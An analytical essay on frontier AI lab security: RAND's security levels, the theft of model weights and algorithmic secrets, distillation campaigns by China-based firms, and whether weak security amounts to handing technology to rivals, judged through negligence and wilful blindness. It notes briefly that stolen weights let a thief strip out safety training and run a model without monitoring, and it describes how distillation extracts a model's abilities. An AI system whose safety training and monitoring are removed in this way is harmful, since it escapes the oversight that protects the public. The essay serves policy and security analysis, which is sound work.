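# Weak security at AI labs as unacknowledged sharing with rivals

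## What can leak from an AI lab, and how well it is guarded

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Much of their value lies in information, which a thief can copy without the owner noticing. Security researchers and former American officials have warned for years that hackers and spies working for a rival state, above all China, could do this. Some critics go further and say that security this weak amounts to giving the technology to rivals. A stranger suggestion is that a state or a firm might leave such leaks open on purpose, as its half of an unspoken bargain of the kind the economist Thomas Schelling described. No public evidence shows anyone doing so with frontier AI. Both ideas depend on what there is to take, what the taker can do with it, and how hard it is to get.

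Leakage here means that a rival obtains something the owner has not openly authorised it to have. This can be a finished model, the methods for making models, or some of a model's abilities, which the rival copies by asking the model many questions.

### Model weights

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which runs to terabytes for the largest models. Most later discussion of how to guard that file starts from a study by RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to national security work. The study singled out the weights because they embody all the data, methods and computing power that went into them (RAND, 2024). Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense, but needs the model's architecture (the layout into which the numbers fit), which the file itself may reveal,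 and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

A thief who has the weights can also strip out the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in the talk *Security*, and use the model without any company monitoring it.

Stealing a model does not give the thief the next one, so the stolen copy loses value as the victim releases better versions. A single query costs little to run, but a state that wants millions of people or thousands of automated agents to use the model at once needs data centres full of specialised chips. Stolen models may not always fall behind in this way. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, plan chiefly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. If a model can do most of the work of designing its successor, whoever steals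 it also gains the equivalent of most of a research staff, and mainly lacks computing power.

### Algorithmic secrets

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models, or for training them more cheaply. Their value is easiest to see in how fast methods improve. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer using year-old methods needs nearly three times as much computing power for the same result, and one using two-year-old methods needs eight times as much. These figures overstate what a rival could gain from theft alone, because much of the progress was published and rivals also make their own discoveries.

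A rival can use a leaked model immediately, but it benefits from a leaked method only when it trains a model, and then it benefits each time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned the technique before publication would have had nothing to deploy that day, but it would have had an advantage in every later model it trained.

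The rival needs chips, data and capable engineers to use the method. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks, after a final training run that cost a reported $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier research, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Good methods helped DeepSeek get more out of its hardware, but it still needed a lot of hardware. The same secret is therefore worth much more to a well-equipped laboratory in Beijing than to a small group with a few machines, unless the group can sell it. Some secrets lose their value within weeks because someone else discovers them independently, while others stay valuable for years.

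### Distilled abilities

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A rival opens accounts, asks the model a great many questions and trains on the answers, so it doesn't need to break into anything. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that China-based companies were doing this to American models, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*.

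Through distillation, a rival gains abilities only to the extent that the original model's answers show them. It needs a reasonably good model of its own and the computing power to train it, and it learns little about how the original was developed. When the original improves, the rival has to collect new answers. Unlike stealing weights, distillation ordinarily cannot copy a model that the lab has not yet released. But it is very hard to stop altogether, because a lab that sells access to its model has to answer customers' questions. The lab can limit how many questions each customer asks, as RAND recommends.

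### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study also introduced the scale that nearly everyone now uses to rate the labs' security. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, sorts attackers into five classes by their people, time and money, and defines a matching security level for each (SL1 to SL5).

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
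| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates; disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with access |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

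The wording is more cautious for SL5 than for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its class of attacker, while one could "plausibly" claim that a system at SL5 thwarts most attackers in its class. The steps between levels are also very unequal, and the attacker's budget grows a thousandfold between SL3 and SL5.

These levels describe the protection of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, and a lab can rate high on one scale and low on the other. A newspaper report that a lab is "at level 3" usually refers only to the weights.

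### Where the labs stand

The latest estimate comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the report. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) also retells it, but says only that both companies are below SL3. All of these claims come from the one newspaper report.

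Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about precision, but Anthropic had already conceded the main point in an August 2026 risk report: its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who chain together software flaws that nobody else knows of. Anthropic added that no other frontier developer met that standard either.

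*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an assessment from about mid-2026, agrees. It placed the frontier companies broadly at SL3, with a few measures closer to SL4. Anthropic, for instance, allowed only approved programs to run and limited how fast data could leave its network. SL4 requires that limit to be enforced in hardware, but Anthropic enforced it in the network.

Older estimates are now useful mainly for showing how lab security has changed. In May 2025, Thiergart judged that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* said that no company yet met SL3. If all the estimates used the scale in the same way, which nobody has checked, the labs improved by about one level in a year and a half.

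SL3 is respectable security for an ordinary business, but it leaves a lab open to the fourth class of attacker. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred operations of that class a year. A state would therefore have a good chance of getting in even if the lab were not its highest priority.

A given security level also doesn't provide the same protection from year to year. RAND measured attackers by headcount and money, and AI changes how much a small team can do. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites figures showing that the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. If ten people with good models can now do the work of a hundred, a lab still at SL3 faces SL4 attacks from criminals too.

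### Why strong protection is slow and costly

Many of a lab's staff work with the weights when they train the model, adjust it or study its internals. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them fell to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets researchers use a model without being able to copy it only partly resolves this disagreement.

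Private companies have weaker powers than governments to vet the staff who handle their secrets. Thiergart argued that American security clearances take too long for the industry, that many of its engineers are foreign citizens it could not replace, and that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, to which security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, leaves open whether any company can vet its staff well enough without the state's help.

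Customers reach the models over the internet, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with products then on the market. The draft standard would therefore put development on a network with no outside connection and keep the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building and with a deliberately slow outgoing line. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to cross a connection of one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second, and someone may notice the transfer in that time. The drafters admit that the slow line could also make it impractical to train one model across several sites, and RAND's experts disagreed strongly over whether such limits can work without crippling legitimate use.

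Some of the hardware needed to protect model weights does not exist. Weights must be decrypted for a model to run, so the chip running it has to protect them even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in the commercial chips available as of March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relied on a separate processor to keep its memory isolated, and chip makers did not include physical attacks in the threats they designed against. New security features take years to develop, and a lab that has not pressed for them early cannot add them later.

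This is why the timetables are long. In its 2024 coverage of RAND's study, SecurityWeek cited an estimate that the necessary measures could take five years to put in place. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard, wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Under this plan, a lab that was ready could still decide not to adopt SL5.

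Algorithmic secrets are even harder to guard, because a slow line doesn't protect them. A page of notes passes through it in a fraction of a second, and an engineer can carry the idea home in memory. Participants in RAND's workshop on the subject said that some of the most important ideas in the field could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Guarding these secrets against top-priority state operations would mean banning remote work for the people who know them, limiting their travel, and perhaps housing them on the premises, and few researchers agreed to such terms when they took their jobs.

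### What outsiders cannot know

Labs do not publish their security levels, which is reasonable because a precise account of their defences would help attackers. Outsiders rely on the companies' partial disclosures, remarks by people with some inside knowledge, and reviews done at a distance. A single rating would be misleading anyway, because an attacker needs only one way in. RAND stresses that heavy spending against hackers does not make up for an unguarded door or a bribed employee. A lab with SL4 software controls could still lose its weights through a forgotten second copy.

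The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none have happened, because a competent spy service leaves few traces and a victim may keep quiet about those it finds. Even full access to a lab would not settle how well it is guarded, because experts disagree about which measures are enough. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state operation given top priority. If the second group is right, even SL5 would mostly just delay such an attacker and raise its costs.

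Outsiders cannot learn from a security rating why a gap is still open. A lab that is waiting for a chip nobody makes yet may get the same score as one that has chosen not to fix the gap.

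## The claim that weak security hands the technology to rivals

In July 2019 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir who then sat on Facebook's board, told a conservative conference in Washington that the FBI and the CIA should ask Google three questions. The first was how many foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated its AI work, and the second was whether its senior managers thought Chinese intelligence had thoroughly infiltrated the company. The third was whether that belief explained what he called a "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with the Chinese military and not the American one. He suggested that the managers might have reasoned that any technology they didn't let out the front door would be stolen out the back door anyway. Google replied that it had no dealings with the Chinese military, as Fox Business reported in *Google denies Peter Thiel's allegation of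 'treasonous' links to China*.

Before Thiel's speech, in March 2019, the acting defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told a Senate hearing that Google's work in China directly benefited the Chinese military, according to *Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing “Direct Benefit” to China’s Military* (2019), from Senator Hawley's office. After the speech, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that he and President Trump had found no evidence of Google working with China's government or military, according to *The question of ‘patriotism’ in U.S.-China tech collaboration* (Su, 2019). Both statements can be true, because a company's research can help an army it has never dealt with. Thiel moved towards this weaker claim in August, when he said that what Google developed in China "gets handed on" even if Google did not work with the military (TechNode, 2019).

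In April 2021 Thiel offered an anecdote in place of his earlier question. At the Nixon Seminar's *Big Tech & China* (2021), he said Google insiders had told him they might as well give the technology out through the front door, because "it would get stolen anyway". He added that China had not needed to steal much of its AI because the West had handed it over. NBC New York reported that Google called the allegations baseless. Thiel did not name the insiders, so his word is the only evidence that anyone at Google reasoned this way.

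The most quoted line in the debate comes from a sarcastic post by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In March 2024 he was arguing online with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, who had asked whether Andreessen would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Andreessen replied that if AI really resembled the atomic bomb, the labs should have armed guards and constant surveillance of their staff. Instead, he wrote, their security resembled Swiss cheese, and he assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. He concluded that OpenAI should be nationalized at once. His next post began, "Of course every part of this is absurd", as Confino (2024) records in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*. Andreessen was mocking the case for closed AI, according to Hetzner (2024) in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security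 equivalent of swiss cheese’*, and did not want the government to step in. He may still have believed what he said about security, and Elon Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's technology. But Andreessen offered no evidence for the nightly downloads, which he had only assumed as part of a thought experiment.

Three months later Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently fired, quoted the passage without the disclaimer. His essay *Situational Awareness* forecast that American labs might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human experts across most fields, by about 2027. He accused the labs of protecting the technology no better than an ordinary startup protects its software. He wrote that it "would at least be more honest" to sell the secrets directly to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

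Harris and Harris (2025), of the consultancy Gladstone AI, concluded in *America's Superintelligence Project* that all American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", and probably penetrated by other powers too. They interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers and former intelligence officers. In an earlier investigation, lab insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did.

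### Opposite conclusions from the same belief

Harris and Harris concluded that the United States has no lead until it secures the labs, and they planned a government-backed project to do so. Aschenbrenner also wanted the government to help secure them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, held much the same view of security but concluded that labs should publish their models. In 2024 he argued that America's adversaries are very good at espionage, that a model small enough for a thumb drive is fairly easy to steal, and that most technology companies are far from making it harder. Keeping models closed would therefore not keep them from China and would disadvantage allies and smaller organisations, according to Slashdot's summary, *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*. Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz has also argued for open models. The blurb for an interview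 with him, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), calls secrecy at Google and OpenAI a delusion because the two companies employ so many Chinese nationals. That is a poor reason on its own, because nationality is not evidence of spying.

In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) argues that America should not let its labs advance the frontier until they can keep out state hackers, because a stolen automated researcher would erase the lead that is supposed to give the country time to be cautious.

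So the belief that the labs leak has served as a reason to cooperate with China (if Thiel's story is true), to publish, to build fortresses and to stop. What separates these positions is mostly a further belief about whether anyone can stop the leaks at a price worth paying. Writing the argument out in steps makes that easier to see:

1. The assets matter: a rival that obtains them gains something important.
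2. Rivals can take them.
3. The lab knows this.
4. The lab could prevent it at a bearable cost.
5. Therefore, leaving the assets exposed is equivalent to transferring them.

Zuckerberg and Horowitz reject the fourth step, at least for many models. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on it, or something close to it, because nobody can reasonably blame a company for failing to do something impossible.

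### Equivalent in effect, in blame or in intent

The word "equivalent" in the conclusion can mean at least three things, and they need different support.

| Meaning | What it claims | Which steps it needs | What it needs besides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect | The rival ends up with what a handover would have given it | 1 and 2 | The rival really does take the assets, about as soon and as completely |
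| Same blame | The lab has done something as bad as handing them over | 1 to 4 | Knowingly allowing a preventable theft is as wrong as making a gift |
| Same intent | The lab wants the rival to have them | None of them is enough | Evidence of purpose |

Weak security can give a rival the technology whether or not the lab knows about the weakness. If Chinese intelligence copies a model through a software flaw that nobody else had discovered, China has the model just as if the lab had sent it, even though the lab may be entirely innocent. But the second step of the argument is only that rivals can take the assets, and weak security doesn't give them the technology until they do.

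A lab that leaves its best model badly exposed is reckless even if nobody steals it. The lab can sometimes be blamed even if it did not know of the weakness, since a careful owner would have looked for it. But failing to look is negligence, which most people judge less harshly than a deliberate sale to a hostile state. To make the blame equal, a critic has to show that the lab knew of the weakness and had an affordable remedy, and then defend the moral claim that allowing the theft is as bad as making the transfer. People who see an important difference between doing harm and allowing it will reject that claim even if they accept all the facts.

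Intent is separate from knowing about a leak or being able to prevent it. A shopkeeper who leaves the till open to save time may know that someone will eventually take the money and still not want to give it away. An outsider would be more suspicious if the shopkeeper knew this and could easily have closed the till, but saving time explains the open till just as well. A lab that secretly wanted a leak could also lack any affordable way to prevent it, so even the fourth step is not strictly necessary for intent.

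Aschenbrenner's remark about honesty is forceful because it shifts between these meanings. His evidence is about effects, namely what China could obtain and how easily. But calling a sale "more honest" suggests that the labs are concealing a transfer, which is a claim about what they have decided to do. In context, he was accusing them of carelessness and of putting their commercial position ahead of the national interest.

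### How much the assets are worth to a rival

Even Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4's weights in 2024, without the method behind them, would not do much for China. He wrote that stealing weights would become dangerous once a model could automate AI research. He was more worried about algorithmic secrets. By his estimate, holding them could soon be equivalent to having ten to a hundred times as much computing power, while American export controls on chips perhaps tripled Chinese labs' costs. These are rough forecasts, and they assume that a rival would not find the same methods by itself.

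Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told senators in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative, and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the idea that Chinese advances rest solely on theft. She did not deny the theft, but said that distillation is one of several causes, legitimate and illegitimate, that let Chinese companies follow so closely. How much a leak helps a rival therefore depends on what the rival would have achieved without it. If Chinese researchers would have found a stolen method themselves in six months, the theft gains them six months. Some stolen assets help even less. Toner noted that chip designs are of limited use to a thief without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of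 which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

Five months later the NSA, CISA and the FBI took a harsher view in their warning about distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They called distillation the core of Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They named six companies, reported that these had extracted billions of tokens of text from American models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew.

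The agencies had access to intelligence that Toner lacked, and their statement is newer. But they inferred that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are better evidence of how much the companies want American models' outputs than of how much those outputs contribute to their progress. Some of the advisory's details also need care, since it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by the middle of 2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because distillation can be central to a company's strategy while the results still depend on its chips and engineers.

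The advisory creates a different problem for the critics, because distillation is the flow of technology to China with the best public evidence, and guarding the model weights more closely would not stop it. If the agencies are right about its importance, much of what rivals gain has little to do with the weak security that Andreessen and Aschenbrenner described.

### What rivals could take and what they have taken

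Few people dispute that a capable state could break into a frontier lab. The leading companies are at about the third of RAND's five security levels, and even small attackers have broken in. In July 2026 the security startup Hacktron got into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, as Harjas recounts.

Publicly documented thefts are much rarer than the rhetoric suggests. Toner listed three cases. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who worked at Google, took large volumes of confidential files in 2022 and 2023, many of them about the company's AI chips. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted of AI-related economic espionage. In April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. All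 three cases are serious, but none is a theft of a frontier model's weights, and Toner did not attribute the OpenAI or Mercor attacks to any state.

Harris and Harris go well beyond this when they write that the CCP has almost certainly penetrated *all* the labs. A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong that claim is. Suppose that each of five labs faces one serious state operation a year, that each operation has a 30% chance of success, and that the outcomes are independent. After three years, the chance that spies have penetrated any particular lab is about 66%. The chance that they have penetrated at least one is over 99%, but the chance that they have penetrated all five is only about 12%. For that last chance to reach 90%, the chance for each lab would have to be about 98%. Real labs use some of the same software, so one flaw could expose several of them at once, which would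 bring the chance for all five closer to the chance for at least one. Still, the claim that China has penetrated every American lab needs much more evidence than the claim that it has penetrated at least one.

"Penetrated" is also vague. It could describe a spy who reads one engineer's email or one who copies the newest model every month, and only the second is close to handing over the technology. Insiders made the stronger claim to Harris and Harris, that states regularly stole weights, but they remain anonymous, and outsiders cannot check whether they had seen evidence of theft or shared a suspicion common in the industry.

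Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges to copy its models' abilities. This is a modest reason to doubt the nightly downloads, because companies that already received all of America's AI research and code every night would have had less need to copy models this way. The copying fits better with partial, difficult access than with complete, easy access, but it does not settle the matter. An intelligence service might not share stolen files with commercial companies, and a developer that had a rival's code could still want the rival's model's answers as training data.

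### What the labs know and what they could afford

The labs know in general terms that they are vulnerable. Anthropic has admitted this, and Aschenbrenner pointed out that in 2024 Google DeepMind placed itself at the bottom of its own five-step security scale. This general awareness does not tell a lab whether a theft is happening. Harris and Harris wrote that most lab executives underestimate how effective state espionage can be. They also printed an objection from a former OpenAI researcher, who thought the company's leaders understood the danger but did not care, because better security might make them lose the race. The researcher called this a guess and claimed no direct knowledge.

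The argument is most open to challenge on the cost of security. Miles Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (early 2025) addressed people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from a determined state, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, accepted much of their case, including that most algorithmic secrets would be too expensive to guard. He thought weights were a much better target for protection, because hardly anyone who uses a model, even among researchers, needs to hold them directly. A lab could keep them in the digital equivalent of a deep vault and let only questions and answers through. Brundage compared this to protecting the secret keys behind online commerce, which companies routinely keep safe even though billions of people rely on them every day. The aim is to make stealing a model cost more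 than building one.

Aschenbrenner was more hopeful about algorithmic secrets. He thought only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of a given breakthrough, and he noted that some trading firms keep their strategies secret even though an hour's conversation could reveal them. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because trading firms mostly guard against competitors, and foreign intelligence services have less reason to prioritize a trading firm than an AI lab.

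Aschenbrenner argued that security is worth some slowdown, because America would do better to progress at 90% of its pace and keep the results as a national edge than to keep no edge because everything leaks. This argument leaves out the progress that the rival makes on its own. Suppose that in a year an American lab at full speed advances ten steps and a Chinese lab advances seven by its own efforts, so the lead grows by three steps. If there is an 80% chance that theft wipes out that gain, the expected gain is only 0.6 of a step. Security that slows the American lab by one step reduces the possible gain to two, so it is worthwhile if it brings the chance of theft below 70%, which is a modest improvement. But if security slows the lab by three steps, the lead stops growing even if nothing is stolen. The better the rival is at its own research, the less slowdown the leader can accept, so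 Toner's view of Chinese talent matters to this limit as well as to the value of what China steals.

An individual lab faces a harder choice than the country does, because its closest competitor may be in the same city. Brundage observed that no company was more than a few months ahead of the next, so one that took on a heavy security burden alone could lose its researchers and its position. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons. He also cited a security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights even after a complete private crash programme, if stealing them were its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the probability down to single digits.

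The fourth step is therefore false for a single lab facing a state's most determined effort, and more plausible for the industry and the government acting together. If companies could share the cost of research into secure chips and software, as Brundage proposed, then the government is partly to blame for their not doing so. The labs have less excuse for weak security against ordinary espionage. Toner cited RAND's finding that they could make many improvements immediately, and Aschenbrenner thought they could at least match the practices of secretive hedge funds.

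### "It will be stolen anyway, so share it"

The reasoning that Thiel attributed to Google would be sound only if a theft were practically certain, imminent and complete, and if the thief were the only recipient anyone feared. Secrecy would then slow the lab down and protect nothing. If any of these conditions fails, sharing gives away something that theft would not have taken.

Delaying a leak by a year can be valuable even if the leak is certain to happen eventually. At the rate of progress that RAND's second study reported, a follower whose methods were eight months out of date could pay up to $200 million for a training run that costs the leader $100 million. Aschenbrenner cared more about what the leader could do with the time. He argued that a lead of one or two years might leave room to make a dangerous system safe, while a lead of one or two months would mean a headlong race.

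A thief also gets only what it finds, and stolen files may record little of the practical know-how that Toner counted among a lab's algorithmic secrets. Colleagues in a joint research project can explain which experiments failed and why a setting matters, while a spy with a copied folder may not know whether it holds the version that worked. Zuckerberg's remark about thumb drives also fits small models better than the largest ones, which Toner thought a thief could steal, though not trivially.

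Finally, publishing a model gives it to everyone, including groups that could not have stolen it. Suppose that ten governments and armed groups would put a model to dangerous use, and that only two of them could steal it, each with an 80% chance. Secrecy would then lead to 1.6 dangerous recipients on average, and publication to ten. Aschenbrenner used a similar point against people who worry only about China, since Russia, Iran and North Korea also have capable hackers. Zuckerberg would answer that the other recipients are mostly allies, universities and small companies. That is a good argument for publishing a model that does little harm, but it rests on the benefits of openness and would be equally good if nobody stole models.

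Zuckerberg's later decisions suggest that he does not think secrecy is futile either. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, as Fortune (2025) reported. In August 2026 Meta said it would resume releasing some of its models, beginning with Muse Glim, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Holding back a model on safety grounds makes sense only if it keeps the model from somebody, whether China or a criminal who has no intelligence service to steal it.

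Acting on the inference can also make it true. A company that expects to lose its secrets whatever it does has no reason to pay for better security, and then it does lose them. The inference is most nearly sound for ideas that spread through conversation and that other labs would soon discover anyway, which are the secrets Brundage considered too expensive to guard. A lab could publish a method that it expects to lose within weeks and still protect the weights of its best model.

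## Negligence, acceptance or purpose: what the record shows

A lab may leave a security gap open because it overlooked the problem, cannot afford to fix it, or hopes someone will get in. To tell these cases apart, an outsider has to find out what the lab knew and why it left the gap open.

| Step | What the owner knows | Why the gap is open |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Neither it nor a careful owner would know of the weakness | Nobody could reasonably have closed it |
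| Negligence | It knows of the weakness, or would know if it had taken ordinary care | It failed to make a repair that a careful owner would have made |
| Accepted leakage | A rival is taking something | Closing the gap costs too much |
| Purposeful tolerance | A rival is taking something | At least part of the reason is that the owner wants the rival to gain |
| Deliberate sharing | It is making a transfer, which it acknowledges at least to the recipient | It has decided to hand the technology over |

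Many cases fall between negligence and accepted leakage. A lab may know that its network has a weakness but not whether anyone has exploited it. Accepting that risk may be reckless, but it is not the same as accepting a leak.

Acceptance and purpose are hard to separate because in both cases the owner knows about the leak and lets it continue. If offered a free and perfect repair, an owner that was only putting up with the leak would take it, while one that wanted the rival to gain would have a reason to refuse.

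People in the same organisation can also differ in what they know and intend. An engineer may know of a weakness that the chief executive has never heard of, and one government department may be trying to stop a leak that another would rather not raise with Beijing. The knowledge and motives of the people who could have fixed the weakness matter most.

### Choosing not to know

Some owners don't know about a leak because they have taken care not to find out. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) set out a test for it in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha had copied everything but the cosmetic features of SEB's fryer, using a model sold overseas, which would not usually carry American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer whether it was free to sell its own fryer, but didn't tell the lawyer that the design was copied. The justices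 could think of no motive for withholding this except to manufacture a claim of "plausible deniability".

Under the Supreme Court's test, a wilfully blind person believes that something is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. A reckless person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent person should have known of the risk but did not. A lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected this as too weak, partly because a person can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant.

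By this test, a security chief is wilfully blind if they believe a foreign service is probably reading a server and cancel the review that would confirm it, but not if they never order a review because money is short. Critics mostly accuse the labs of knowing in general terms that they are vulnerable and doing too little about it. That is indifference to a known risk, which the court found insufficient.

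Justice Anthony Kennedy argued in dissent that wilful blindness is not knowledge, since a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it is false. Even on the majority's view, wilful blindness only substitutes for knowledge and does not establish motive, because a manager can avoid bad news to save money as easily as to help a rival.

### Telling the steps apart

An owner cannot tolerate a leak it neither knows of nor suspects, so the evidence must first show what the owner knew or suspected. Audit reports, warnings from staff and rejected budget requests show this better than an outsider's opinion that the weakness was obvious.

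The cost of a repair also gives limited evidence of why a lab hasn't made it. Suppose that a leak would cost a lab $100 million. If the lab does not care whether the rival gains, it will pay for any repair that costs less than that. If it privately values the rival's gain at $30 million, the leak has a net cost of only $70 million, and the lab will refuse any repair that costs more. The two labs therefore act differently only when the repair costs between $70 million and $100 million. Both would make a cheaper repair, and neither would make a more expensive one. A gap that stays open is almost no evidence of purpose if the repair is expensive, and somewhat better evidence if it is cheap, though carelessness could still explain it.

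Security gaps that let in only certain intruders would be more suspicious than general carelessness. A careless lab tends to leave gaps wherever security is a nuisance, and any intruder can use them. If a lab caught Russian and Iranian intruders but kept missing Chinese ones who used the same methods, that would be a reason to suspect intent. Uneven protection alone would not show intent, because any sensible lab guards its model weights more closely than its salary records.

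An owner's response to discovering a leak is usually the best evidence of what it wanted, because its knowledge of the leak is no longer in dispute. An owner that closes the gap and warns other companies with the same weakness probably did not want the leak. Silence is harder to interpret, because companies also hide breaches out of embarrassment. Failure to pursue the offenders is also ambiguous. An owner that wanted the transfer would have little reason to punish the people who carried it out, but offenders also go unpunished because they live in China or because a trial would expose more secrets.

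### OpenAI's breach in 2023

The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging is one of the three thefts that Toner listed. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. Slashdot's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*, which summarises the original *New York Times* report, says they also decided not to notify law enforcement because they believed the hacker had no government ties. OpenAI had still not disclosed the breach publicly when the newspaper revealed it in July 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

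*2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024) reports that at least one employee disagreed with the executives and warned that future incidents could have serious consequences for national security.

OpenAI's decision not to call the FBI is the fact that most suggests wilful blindness, since the FBI was better placed than the company to identify the hacker. But to be wilfully blind, the executives would have had to believe that a foreign state was probably responsible, and they reportedly believed the opposite. A company trying to avoid embarrassment would have acted in much the same way. Nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI knowingly left the gap open afterwards, so this evidence supports a finding of negligence at most.

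Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024) that an insider had described to him a conversation between an AI worker and a lab's security official. The official reasoned, oddly, that Chinese theft was not a worry because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. The story is second-hand at best, and the lab is unnamed and may be the same one discussed above.

If the official did say this, the reasoning was poor, because an intelligence service has little reason to advertise what it has stolen. Suppose the official had put the chance of a theft at 50%, thought a thief would have a 10% chance of showing off a matching model within a year, and assumed that no such model would appear without a theft. Seeing none after a year should have lowered the estimate only to about 47%. The mistake was apparently sincere. It would have been wilful blindness if the official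 had suspected a theft and used the absence of a matching model as an excuse not to check the records. Google DeepMind was less relaxed, and had told members of Congress the year before that it was rethinking what it published because of how China might use it.

New state laws would not necessarily have made OpenAI disclose its breach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a description of how they secure unreleased model weights. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but stealing weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A thief who copied a whole model and used it quietly might never trigger a report, and the OpenAI hacker did not take any weights. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours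 to report critical safety incidents. The published security descriptions may be more useful than the incident reports for judging motive, because they record what a lab thought it was protecting and how.

### The distillation campaigns

The labs know much more about distillation than about any theft of weights. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclosed campaigns to copy their models' abilities. As early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

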